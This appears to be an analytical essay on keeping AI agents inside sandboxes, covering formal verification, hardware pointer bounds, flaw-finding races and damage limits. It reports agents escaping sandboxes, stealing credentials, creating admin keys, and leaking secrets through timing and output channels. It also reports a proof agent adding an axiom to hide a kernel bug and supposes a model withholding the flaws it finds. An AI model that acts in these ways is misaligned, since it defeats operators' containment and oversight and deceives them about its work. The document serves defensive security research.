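Suppose code has, on average, one exploitable flaw per 100,000 lines. An agent that could reach all 1.4 million lines of QEMU would have access to an average of 14 flaws, and the chance of there being none would be less than one in a million. With Firecracker's 50,000 lines, the average would be half a flaw and the chance of none would be 61%. If the agent could also reach 50,000 lines of KVM, the chance of none would fall to 37%.

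The flaw rate and the amount of KVM code are invented, and the comparison is unfair to QEMU because no operator enables every device. But the example shows why size matters more against a persistent attacker. A slow attacker might miss all 14 flaws in the large monitor, while a fast one will probably find some, but speed doesn't help if the small monitor has no flaws. The benefit lasts only while the interface stays small, as the flaw in Firecracker's optional PCI support shows.

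There is little evidence on how often current agents could break these stronger boundaries. SandboxEscapeBench does not test them. The hypervisor flaws of 2026 show that escapes are possible, but not how often attempts succeed. Anthropic has found standard hypervisors and gVisor dependable in its own products, though that is one company's experience.

The evidence on gVisor is especially thin. By 2 November, none of the CVE records (identifiers for security flaws) in Anthropic's ledger concerned gVisor, but fewer than half of the 230 records assigned to the company's findings were public. Mythos Preview's failure to exploit the monitor flaw dates from April, and Anthropic's later models are better at turning a memory error into control of a program.

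## Can a sandbox be proved secure?

Engineers can use formal verification to prove that a sandbox has a particular security property, for instance that code inside it can never write to memory outside it. They write a mathematical proof about the program, and a computer checks every step. If the proof's assumptions hold, an agent cannot violate the property, however long it searches for a way. It can still escape if an assumption is false, or do harm in a way the property does not forbid.

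### Search against a proof

The theorem behind a verified sandbox has the form

assumptions ⟹ the property holds in every possible run

A proof covers every possible input to a program, while testing covers only some of them. A program that reads a single kilobyte has 256¹⁰²⁴ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, so neither testers nor attackers can try more than a tiny fraction of them.

A proof changes the earlier arithmetic, in which a persistent attacker almost certainly succeeds eventually. Suppose *q* is the chance that at least one of the proof's assumptions is false. Then the chance that the attacker ever violates the proved property is at most *q*, however many attempts it makes. Nobody can calculate *q* precisely, but engineers can list the assumptions and examine them one by one.

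### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified kernel is seL4, a microkernel. It handles only basic jobs such as memory protection, scheduling and passing messages, and leaves device drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. When its developers published their first proof in 2009, the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. According to Lin (2026), in *Paper Notes*, the proof had about 200,000 lines, or roughly 23 for every line of C, and took about 11 person-years.

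The developers have proved three main properties:

- **Functional correctness.** The C code does only what a mathematical specification allows. According to seL4's *What the Proof Implies*, this rules out whole classes of common errors, including buffer overflows.
- **Integrity.** A program cannot change data without authorisation.
- **Confidentiality.** A program cannot learn information without authorisation.

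*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) describes a further proof that the compiled code behaves as the C code specifies. On processors with this proof, nobody has to trust the compiler. In August 2026, Proofcraft, a company that works on the proofs, announced that it had completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong.

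| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of Arm assembly and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | An ordinary programming mistake |
| The hardware works as the model predicts | A processor flaw or a physical fault |
| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | A mistake in the assembly code that does this |
| The developers found every condition needed for the kernel's own use of virtual memory | Human error, because the proof checker cannot tell whether one is missing |
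| Devices that write directly to memory are absent or behave properly | A bad driver lets a device overwrite the kernel |
| The model includes every channel that could carry information (confidentiality only) | Information leaks through timing |

seL4's confidentiality proof assumes that its hardware model includes every relevant information channel. The seL4 developers write of this assumption, "We know this not to be the case," so the proof covers only the channels in the model.

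The proofs also apply only to certain versions and settings. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 does not give someone a verified kernel, and that a verified kernel does not guarantee an isolated system, because the design and initial set-up matter too. For example, an operator could give the agent access to the wrong memory. Using several processor cores is another difficulty, which Proofcraft is addressing by extending the proofs to a design that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core.

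The verified 2009 version of seL4 ran about as fast as other high-performance kernels in its family. Developers have used seL4 in defence systems, including a military drone.

### A leak that breaks no rule

Suppose a kernel runs an agent, A, and a helper program, B, which can contact the internet. The agent holds a 256-bit secret key that it needs for its work. The developers have proved that A can use only the memory *M*ᴬ and B only the memory *M*ᴮ, and that

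*M*ᴬ ∩ *M*ᴮ = ∅

B therefore cannot read the key from A's memory. But the two programs take turns on one processor, and A can end its turn early. If A uses a full turn to signal a 1 and a short turn to signal a 0, B can work out each bit from how long it waited. If a pair of turns takes up to 20 milliseconds, A can send the whole key in about five seconds without either program touching the other's memory.

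A may have an even simpler route. If the operator lets A send B a one-byte status code every second, A can use those codes to send the 32-byte key in 32 seconds, while the kernel delivers each message exactly as its specification requires.

To rule out such leaks, the developers would need a stronger property called non-interference. Let *O*ᴮ(*s*) be everything that B can observe when the secret is *s*. Non-interference requires that

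*O*ᴮ(*s*) = *O*ᴮ(*s*′) for every pair of secrets *s* and *s*′

If *O*ᴮ leaves out time, the first leak satisfies the rule. If the policy exempts status codes, it allows the second leak. The seL4 confidentiality proof has both limits, since its model omits timing and its policy can authorise messages.

seL4 can block the first leak by giving each group of programs a fixed time slot, so that B's turn starts at the same moment whatever A does. This slows the system, because B cannot use time that A leaves idle. Proofcraft explains that developers once had to build a single schedule into the kernel, but can now load several for different phases of a system's operation. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes work towards proving broader protection against timing leaks.

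### Checking the compiled code

Software fault isolation (SFI) confines code inside a single process by restricting the machine instructions it can use. A compiler rewrites the untrusted program so that every memory access stays within one region. According to *Gobi* (2019), researchers introduced SFI in 1993.

WebAssembly, a portable code format that runs in all major browsers, uses this approach. A program refers to memory by a 32-bit index *i* instead of a full address. If the host reserves 2³² bytes starting at address *b*, then

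*b* ≤ *b* + *i* < *b* + 2³²

for every possible index, so the program cannot name anything outside. Real instructions can also add a constant to the index, so hosts reserve a somewhat larger range. *Exploring the Use of WebAssembly in HPC* (2023) explains that an access beyond the program's own memory causes a fault, which the host can handle.

WebAssembly has a formal specification and a machine-checked proof of type safety, according to *Whose baseline compiler is it anyway?* (2023). The proof covers the language, but the processor runs machine code that a compiler produces from it. If a compiler bug lets an index grow beyond 32 bits, the program can escape the sandbox even though the proof is correct.

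One remedy is to have a checker read the machine code after compilation and accept it only if every memory access and jump follows a form known to be safe. The checker can be much simpler than a compiler because it only has to recognise safe code, not produce fast code. If a compiler bug leaves out a restriction, the checker rejects the program before it can escape. The compiler is therefore no longer part of the trusted computing base, which still includes the checker, the processor and the software that connects the program to the host.

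The next step is to prove the checker correct, which *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (2025) does for a recent SFI design. The paper also cites WebAssembly projects that took other approaches, such as proving the compiler or the runtime software correct.

*Keel* (2026) applies a similar idea to BPF programs, which are small programs that Linux runs inside its kernel. Each program comes with a certificate of its safety, which a verified checker in the kernel examines. The developers still tested Keel with about 64 million altered certificates, because their proof assumes that the real compiler and memory behave as modeled. Keel did not crash, hang or leak memory in these tests. The same tests found failures in the checker of another system, BCF, including inputs that could halt a machine with certain settings.

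SFI adds little runtime overhead. *Whose baseline compiler is it anyway?* describes WebAssembly's overhead on modern processors as very low, and *Gobi* notes that SFI avoids the overhead of sending messages between processes. *Isolation Without Taxation* (2021) cites Mozilla's use of WebAssembly to secure Firefox. Developers can often recompile existing C and C++ code to use SFI, which makes it suitable for an agent's file converter or image library.

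A full development environment is harder to move to WebAssembly, because a WebAssembly program has no access to files or the network unless the host supplies functions for them. Each function adds to the boundary that must be secured. One that could open any file on the host would make the memory proof almost irrelevant.

### Bounds on every pointer

CHERI, a set of extensions to processor designs, enforces similar limits in hardware on individual pointers. An ordinary pointer is a number, so a program that miscalculates it may reach any of its own memory. A CHERI pointer also carries a lower bound *b*, an upper bound *t*, a set of permissions and a hidden tag that marks it as genuine. CHERI's designers call this pointer a capability, which is unrelated to Linux capabilities.

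An attempt to use *n* bytes at address *a* succeeds only if the tag is set, the permissions allow the operation, and

*b* ≤ *a* and *a* + *n* ≤ *t*

A program can make a new pointer from an old one, but only with the same or narrower bounds and the same or fewer permissions. If it overwrites a pointer with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag, so an attacker cannot forge a pointer by writing the right bytes.

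In the earlier isAdmin example, suppose the text has addresses 1000 to 1015 and isAdmin is at 1016. The pointer to the text has *b* = 1000 and *t* = 1016. Writing a seventeenth character would need *t* to be at least 1017, so the processor stops an attack that control-flow integrity (CFI) and shadow stacks miss. But if the programmer stored the text and isAdmin in one record, and the pointer's bounds cover the whole record, the write succeeds.

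*CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) notes that programmers can often recompile C and C++ programs for CHERI with few or no changes, whereas moving to a memory-safe language such as Rust means rewriting them. Basic CHERI does not catch the use of uninitialised variables, and protecting heap memory that a program has freed and reused adds overhead and complexity. CHERI also does not inherently protect against deliberately induced hardware faults.

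It also leaves logic errors alone. The proxy in the Claude Cowork leak would have approved the same upload on a CHERI processor.

CHERI can also divide a process into compartments, but this depends on software handing out the right pointers. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (2026) reports that a malicious library could escape its compartment on two CHERI operating systems and read a private key from the main program. The hardware rules held, but the designers had wrongly assumed that the library could not reach any pointer leading to the key.

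The same paper describes CHERI's performance penalty as relatively small, but CHERI requires new processors. In *Escaping the Quicksand*, Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026) consider replacing today's hardware and software wholesale infeasible. They add that if memory safety were fixed, problems at higher and lower levels would soon become more prominent.

### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, writing proofs took so much work that only small systems could be verified. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would change this, because a proof checker rejects a model's mistakes and makes it try again. Early results were mixed. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026) tested two reasoning models on a seL4 theorem that people had proved in three steps. Both models recognised the theorem's source but misused a specialised step that the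 proof needed.

By September, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had used Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). The work took 102 days and produced 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of C and assembly, or about 240 lines of proof per line of code. That is ten times seL4's ratio, but agents wrote much of the proof. Comparing 102 days with seL4's 11 person-years exaggerates the improvement, because the xv6 team could build on years of earlier research and did not prove confidentiality.

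In other respects, the xv6 proof goes further than seL4's. It covers the start-up code, the assembly code and running on several cores. It also applies to the compiled kernel, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct.

The proof also covers a simple sandbox modelled on seccomp. Any program run in the sandbox is unable to corrupt the kernel and can change only files that its parent had already opened. But it can fool the user by printing a fake command prompt, because the theorem allows any console output until the machine restarts.

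Other teams have verified parts of widely used software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues report in *AlphaProof Code* (2026) that Google DeepMind's agents did the same for the library behind the Signal messaging app. Further figures for Anthropic's project are in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) and OpenNET's Russian news report, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

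| Software | What the team proved | Lines of proof | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| xv6 | The kernel keeps its safety rules, and several programs behave as specified | 1.6 million | Leaks between processes; no guarantee that programs keep making progress |
| 123 open-source libraries | No crash or memory error from 239 entry points | About 180 million | Inputs of 64 MB or more, threads, hardware faults |
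| Signal's library | Secrecy and authentication properties of the protocol | About 6.5 million | Relies on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model |

#### Mistakes outside the proof

AI can also help attackers look for errors in what a proof relies on, such as the proof checker, though Kleppmann considered it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past one. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in software, including the checker of Lean, the proof language de Moura created. Lean's developers published two reports in August on flaws that could undermine its proofs.

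Lean now comes with four additional checkers, so users can compare their results. Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved it consistent. On a large mathematics library, it uses 69% as many processor instructions as the official checker, so verification did not make it slower in this case. A second is a Rust translation of the first, so a bug in Lean's own compiler is unlikely to affect both. Using several checkers is a form of defence in depth, and there is some reason to expect them to fail independently.

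The model of the hardware can also be wrong. Of the 13 bugs Kaashoek and Zeldovich found, 11 were in xv6 and its programs, and another was in the standard RISC-V processor model, which could restore access to a page of memory after the kernel had removed it. They now compare their model's behaviour with that of an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor design.

A correct proof can also prove the wrong thing. The xv6 team discovered late in the project that its theorem about crash recovery was empty, because it assumed that the disk returned to its original state at every restart. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers had not read that far. Another agent, unable to complete a proof because the kernel had a bug, added an axiom that assumed the problem did not occur. An automatic report listing the axioms exposed it. People can leave most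 of a million-line proof to the checker, but they still have to read the theorem and its assumptions.

### Unverified software inside a verified boundary

A sandbox needs a proof only for its boundary, so a coding agent can still use the unverified compilers, package managers, browsers and other software it needs to be useful. The xv6 theorem, for example, allows arbitrary unverified programs inside the sandbox. According to the seL4 white paper, seL4 can act as a hypervisor and run a complete Linux system as a guest. An agent could then use ordinary Linux software, and a flaw in the guest's kernel would not by itself give the agent control of seL4.

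The boundary of a practical sandbox is still much larger than xv6. At xv6's ratio of proof to code, Firecracker's 50,000 lines would need about 12 million lines of proof, and QEMU's 1.4 million lines would need more than 330 million. Anthropic's project produced well over 12 million lines, but one large connected proof could be much harder than many separate ones. Neither estimate includes KVM, which both monitors usually depend on.

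Another obstacle is modelling the whole system. In *Escaping the Quicksand*, Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod conclude that proving that a hypervisor written in Rust "securely encapsulates untrusted AI components" would require tested mathematical descriptions of the processor, Rust, the compiler's intermediate language and the way programs are linked and loaded. Researchers would also have to fit these descriptions together. Some of this work is moving quickly. In October, two months after their paper, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux process on x86, the processor family that many servers use.

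Any change to the software can also invalidate a proof. Recompiling xv6 after a small edit can move instructions and addresses throughout the kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that an agent could repair the proofs within several hours each time. This is fast enough for many security patches to a small kernel, but a larger system might take longer.

Even a complete proof of a hypervisor would not cover the services that an agent is allowed to contact. The agents in the Hugging Face incident sent their requests through Artifactory, and they could have done so even if a verified hypervisor had met every guarantee in its specification.

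## Can defenders find the holes before the agent does?

Defenders can find many of a sandbox's flaws first, because they can run the same automated search as an attacker before any agent enters the sandbox. But maintainers are fixing flaws much more slowly than AI models are finding them, and a new model may find flaws that every earlier search missed.

### The owner's head start

The hopeful argument is that a sandbox's owner has the source code, chooses the configuration, can act before an attacker does and can use the same AI models.

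Having the source code gives defenders only a small advantage over the agent, because most of a sandbox's software is open source and Mythos Preview exploited Windows kernel flaws without any source code. The advantage is larger for code that the sandbox's owner wrote and never published, such as Anthropic's network proxy. The owner can also fix that code without waiting for anyone else. The proxy was the part of Anthropic's sandboxes that failed, so the owner's own code is a sensible place to start searching for flaws.

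Choosing the configuration helps more. An owner who switches off an imitated device puts all its flaws out of the agent's reach, including those nobody has found. The owner can also test the finished sandbox for mistakes, for example by trying to reach the internet from inside it. Anthropic and Irregular could have caught their open connection that way.

The owner moves first, so they can search for holes for weeks before the agent starts its first task. But they have to close every way out, because the agent needs only one, and every software update can bring new flaws.

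How much defenders gain from running the same search as the attacker depends on how many flaws there are and whether two searches tend to find the same ones.

### Sparse and dense flaws

*Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2014) discusses whether the US government should report the flaws it finds or keep them secret. One consideration is whether flaws are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, every fix improves security, according to a passage quoted in *Schneier on Hoarding v. Patching Vulnerabilities* (Goldsmith, 2014). If they are dense, attackers can use other flaws instead.

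Suppose a search finds 20 flaws in a sandbox, and the owner fixes 18 of them (90%). The search missed 2 other flaws if the sandbox is sparse, or 200 if it is dense. An attacker has a 5% chance of finding each remaining flaw, and any one of them is enough to escape. With *k* flaws left, the attacker's chance of escaping is 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

| | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws at the start | 22 | 220 |
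| Chance of escape at the start | 68% | Over 99.99% |
| Flaws left after 18 fixes | 4 | 202 |
| Chance of escape after 18 fixes | 19% | Over 99.99% |

The same 18 fixes help a lot in the sparse sandbox but hardly at all in the dense one. Even fixing 90% of the dense sandbox's 220 flaws would leave 22, as many as the sparse one had at the start.

Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for signs that undiscovered flaws were running out. The rate of discovery showed no clear decline in four operating systems. Even on assumptions that favoured a decline, people took about 2.5 to 3.5 years to find half of the flaws. Rescorla cautioned that the data, from a public database, was of poor quality.

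Two years later, Ozment and Schechter answered in *Milk or Wine* with better data on OpenBSD, whose complete change history let them date each flaw. Among flaws already present in a 1998 version, reports fell from 58 in the first half of a 7.5-year period to 28 in the second, and a statistical model estimated that people had found about 68% of these flaws. These results suggest a limited supply, although they could not measure how hard people were looking. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the study to 22 years and added Firefox. Both programs became more secure with age, but newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

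These estimates also depend on who is searching. Carlini and colleagues report that a thousand runs of Mythos Preview on OpenBSD turned up a flaw that people had missed for 27 years and several dozen other findings. A program that looks almost free of flaws to human reviewers can still contain many that a better searcher could find.

Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) argues that flaws are sparse in well-studied programs, but that there is a huge amount of code and it changes quickly. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that any modern deployed software always has flaws left to find. Both views favour a small sandbox boundary, because it leaves less code to search.

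#### Finding the same flaws

Rescorla assumed in his model that people find flaws in random order. A critic on a mailing list replied that, in his experience, different people tend to find the same flaws, and Rescorla agreed that the question was open.

Overlap between searches helps the owner. Suppose the attacker uses the same model as the owner, and so has only a 0.1% chance of finding each of the 200 flaws that the owner's search missed. If the owner fixes all 20 known flaws, the attacker's chance of escape is

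1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

even though 200 flaws remain. This works only if the owner fixes every known flaw, because the attacker's search would probably find any that were left.

### Searches and fixes in 2026

Mozilla used AI models to search Firefox for security flaws twice in early 2026. The first search, with Claude Opus 4.6, led to fixes for 22 flaws in Firefox 148, according to a Mozilla post quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). The second, with an early version of Mythos Preview, found 271 flaws, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as saying that defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all".

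Holley may be right, but the jump from 22 to 271 mostly shows how much the first search missed. The evidence would be stronger if repeated searches, each with a better model, found fewer and fewer flaws.

Other large companies are also fixing more flaws. Microsoft patched over 1,400 in October, more than in any earlier full year, and attributed the volume to language models, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had over five times as many patches as usual.

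#### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Mythos so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. By October, the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Outsiders cannot see what the partners fix privately, but Anthropic publishes figures for the flaws it reports to open-source projects. The table compares the latest figures with earlier ones that Openwall (2026) recorded.

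| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of patched flaws doubled. At the average pace between those dates, maintainers would need almost four years to clear it, even if Anthropic reported no new flaws.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, gives a harsher count. He found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September.

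*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the counts of 217 and 629 differ because the first includes only ledger entries with the status "fixed", while the second includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. The second count was 421 in September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*), so it rose by 208 while the first rose by 15. VulnCheck's figure therefore understates recent progress, but most reported flaws remain unpatched on either count.

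The backlog partly reflects how recent many of the reports are. In September, the ledger listed 2,096 flaws as reported but not fixed, so more than half of the 4,866 were reported later. Some reports are also wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, and says these may include false positives. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company's OSS Scanner, launched in October, sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them.

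Such reports can create a lot of work for developers. The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, published 34 of the reports it received from Anthropic. It rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Claude's severity ratings are unreliable too. It rated 91.5% of a set of findings as high or critical, but maintainers gave only 51.3% of them those ratings.

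Garrity also criticises the 1,654 ledger entries marked as duplicates, arguing that other people find the flaws first when Anthropic delays its reports. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a bug that matches another of the company's own findings. The duplicates are therefore some evidence that similar models find the same flaws, which would help an owner who searches first and fixes the flaws found.

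### From a patch to a protected machine

A known flaw remains usable until a maintainer fixes it and the sandbox's owner installs the fix. Anthropic warns that its count of patched flaws does not show how many users have installed the patches. In October, Infosecurity Magazine reported Moody's finding that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch.

Releasing a patch can briefly increase the risk of attack. An attacker can compare the software before and after the patch to see what code changed, which often reveals the flaw. In 2004, Rescorla could cite only persistent rumours that attackers did this. The Windows and Firefox experiments described earlier showed that AI models could do it by 2026.

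If a model needs one day to turn a patch into an exploit, an owner who takes 90 days to install the patch is exposed for 89 days. Installing it within a week cuts that to six days at most. A sandbox's owner can usually act faster than a company whose customers have to install its updates, because the owner controls the machines and can pause the agents. But the owner still has to install the patch. During the Hugging Face incident, agents took over a host by adapting a published exploit for a recent kernel flaw.

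Before a patch exists, the owner may not know about the flaw. Anthropic's ledger initially hides the name of the affected software, which keeps it from attackers but also prevents owners from switching off the vulnerable component. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that the company plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027. In April, it had allowed up to 135 days. With faster disclosure, owners would learn of flaws sooner, but so would attackers, possibly before the maintainers had finished a fix.

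The 18,000 issues in EconoTimes' headline were in Anthropic's own systems. The figure is not directly comparable with the 629 open-source patches, because an "issue" may be less serious than a vulnerability. Still, the gap suggests that an organisation can fix problems much faster in systems it controls.

### A stronger model inside the sandbox

When a company first tests a new model, that model may be better at finding flaws than any model the company used to check the sandbox. This removes most of the benefit of overlapping searches. In the earlier example, an attacker with the owner's own model had a 0.1% chance of finding each of the 200 hidden flaws, and an 18% chance of escape. If the new model has a 2% chance with each flaw, its chance of escape is

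1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

Tests with the older model would give no warning of this. If that model failed in all 300 independent attempts to escape, its owner could be about 95% confident that its success rate was below 1%, but would have learned little about the next model's rate.

Abilities can change quickly between models. Opus 4.6 wrote only two exploits in the Firefox test, but Mythos Preview wrote 181 when Carlini and colleagues repeated it. In a separate search of about 7,000 entry points in open-source software, Opus 4.6 never took full control of a program's execution, while Mythos Preview did so on ten fully patched targets. In OpenAI's GitHub incident, a new model found a flaw in a real sandbox after earlier models had given up.

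The owner can use the new model itself to search for flaws, but that search also needs a sandbox. Carlini and colleagues ran their search in a container cut off from the internet and other systems. An owner could start similarly, on a machine that holds nothing valuable, and fix what the model finds before giving it any network access. Searching with several models would also help, because different models exploited different targets in ExploitGym.

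None of this guarantees that the new model will find every flaw before it starts ordinary work. It may have more time to look later or, in the worst case, withhold what it finds. A proof that the boundary is secure would hold regardless of which model is stronger, provided that the proof's assumptions are true.

### The long run

Carlini and colleagues expect AI models to eventually help defenders more than attackers. They compare the models to fuzzers, which feed software large numbers of unusual inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard defensive tool. In the long run, the team expects defenders to use AI to fix bugs "before new code ever ships", but it warns that the transition may be "tumultuous".

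Simple arithmetic supports the long-run case. If new code adds *a* exploitable flaws to a system each year, and defenders remove a fraction *r* of all its flaws by the end of each year, the number left settles at

*a*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If a boundary gains 10 new flaws a year and defenders remove half of all its flaws each year, 10 remain. If they remove 90%, about one remains. At that same rate, a small boundary that gains only one new flaw a year would have about 0.1 left on average, so it would usually have none. But *r* counts only the flaws that people fix, and the Glasswing figures suggest that fixing flaws is harder than finding them.

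Critics doubt that the benefits will spread evenly. In their April essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie complained that Anthropic had not disclosed how often Mythos raised false alarms. The company has since reported that outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. That is only 17% of its candidates, though, and the confirmed findings include some that maintainers already knew about or do not intend to fix. In June, Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that "almost none of them has been patched".

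Schneier and Lie also argue that models work best on widely used software, such as Linux and the major browsers, and that specialised software may benefit less. An attacker with expert knowledge could use a model to find flaws there that general searches miss. Much of a sandbox's boundary is widely used software, so the sandbox's owner benefits from other people's searches. Nobody else will search a private proxy that the owner wrote, but an agent inside the sandbox can send it as many requests as the owner allows.

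## What limits the harm when a sandbox fails?

After an agent escapes, the harm depends on what it can reach next. Operators can limit the harm by keeping credentials and valuable data off the machine, cutting the machine's network connections, discarding it after each task, and reacting quickly to signs of trouble. These measures help even if nobody knew about the flaw the agent used. But they make the agent less useful, and none of them stops every leak, because any output can carry hidden information.

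### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could give private data to someone else's program without the program passing it to its owner. A program that does its job badly leaves evidence in its wrong answers, but a leak usually leaves none. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three categories:

- Storage channels: the program writes the data somewhere that another program can read, such as a temporary file.
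- Legitimate channels: the program hides the data in something it is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for its services.
- Covert channels: the program signals through something that nobody meant to carry information, such as how heavily it loads the computer.

Lampson's strictest remedy was total isolation, which bars the confined program from calling any other program. Lampson judged this "quite impractical", because even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can leak data. Another remedy lets the customer decide what goes into the bill and the covert channels, and the operating system enforces that decision, for instance by slowing the program down. A less demanding remedy, for a customer who can tolerate a small leak, is to limit how much data the covert channels can carry.

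According to course slides from Purdue University, Lipner replied in 1975 that operators can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seems to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

An agent's legitimate output can carry much more data than a bill can. Suppose a sandbox contains a 256-bit key. If the agent can report only "pass" or "fail", it leaks at most one bit per task, so leaking the whole key takes at least 256 tasks. If the agent can return a 10-kilobyte code change, that change could hold more than 300 such keys. A reviewer would notice a key in plain sight but might miss a disguised one, so it is safest to keep the key out of the sandbox.

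Agents can use covert channels too. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed an experiment in which agents in separate virtual machines exchanged test messages through shared hardware, without a network connection or shared writable files. 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026) reports that most of the channels were slow and hard to use. In most of the tests, the researchers had told the agents which kind of channel to try or how to encode the messages. In another, the agents had only a broad list of weaknesses and worked out the rest. The experiment is evidence of what agents can do when asked, but it is weak evidence about whether they would try it unprompted.

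### The same escape from two machines

Suppose two agents use the same unknown kernel flaw to take over the machines that host their sandboxes. Machine A has internet access and a key to the company's cloud account that is valid for 90 days. Machine B has no keys or network connection, only a copy of the code its agent is working on.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Data the agent can read | The code, and everything the key opens | The code |
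| Ways to send data out | Any internet connection | The agent's own output |
| Other systems it can attack | The cloud account, and strangers' computers | None over a network |
| What survives if the operator wipes the machine | Copied data, new accounts, and the key until it expires or someone cancels it | Anything hidden in the output |

Anthropic divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Suppose two machines each have a 5% chance of an escape in a year, and an escape would cost $1 million on machine A but $5,000 on machine B. The expected yearly loss is $50,000 for machine A and $250 for machine B. Better exploit mitigations might cut machine A's chance of an escape to 1%, but its expected loss would still be $10,000, far more than machine B's. In practice, operators have even more reason to limit the damage, because nobody can confidently estimate how likely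 an escape is.

Removing only the credentials or only the network access helps less than removing both. An agent with internet access and no credentials can still attack third parties, as happened in Anthropic's and Meta's tests. It may also find credentials online. According to OpenAI, one agent in the Hugging Face incident found 14 users' credentials in a single public dataset. An agent with a key but no network connection can still leak the key in its output.

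### Credentials outside the sandbox

A coding agent often needs to download a private project and upload its changes, which normally requires a credential. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* describes a way to do this without giving the agent one. The user's GitHub credentials stay encrypted on Anthropic's servers. The agent's virtual machine sends its requests to a proxy, which attaches the credential on the server side.

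An agent that takes over the virtual machine therefore finds no GitHub credential to steal. It can still ask the proxy for anything the proxy permits, such as uploading bad code, until the session ends. A narrow token reduces this risk by allowing fewer operations, for instance only reading one project.

Short-lived tokens limit how long a stolen credential works. If an agent steals a 90-day key at a random moment, the key has 45 days left on average. A four-hour token would have two hours left, 1/540 as long. But a few hours can be enough for an attacker as fast as the agents at Hugging Face.

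Operators also have to replace any secret that an intruder may have copied. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in readable storage and used it to create a new administrator credential. Deleting the first intruders' accounts would not have prevented this, because the key still worked.

The drawback is that some ordinary tools stop working. *Security and data handling*, Anthropic's guide for US government customers, gives the example of a programmer who signs code changes with a key held in a separate key manager. Sandboxed commands cannot reach the key manager by default. On a Mac, the user can open a connection to it, but the guide warns that every sandboxed command in that user's coding sessions can then request signatures.

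### What an approved domain lets an agent do

An operator who allows traffic to a domain usually has one function in mind. If the service there can also store files, send messages and fetch other web pages, the agent can do those things too. In the Claude Cowork leak, the intended function was running the model, and the harmful one was uploading files. Anthropic now calls an allowlist a "capability grant" for this reason. UT Austin course slides apply the same term to every folder and connection that an operator exposes to a sandbox.

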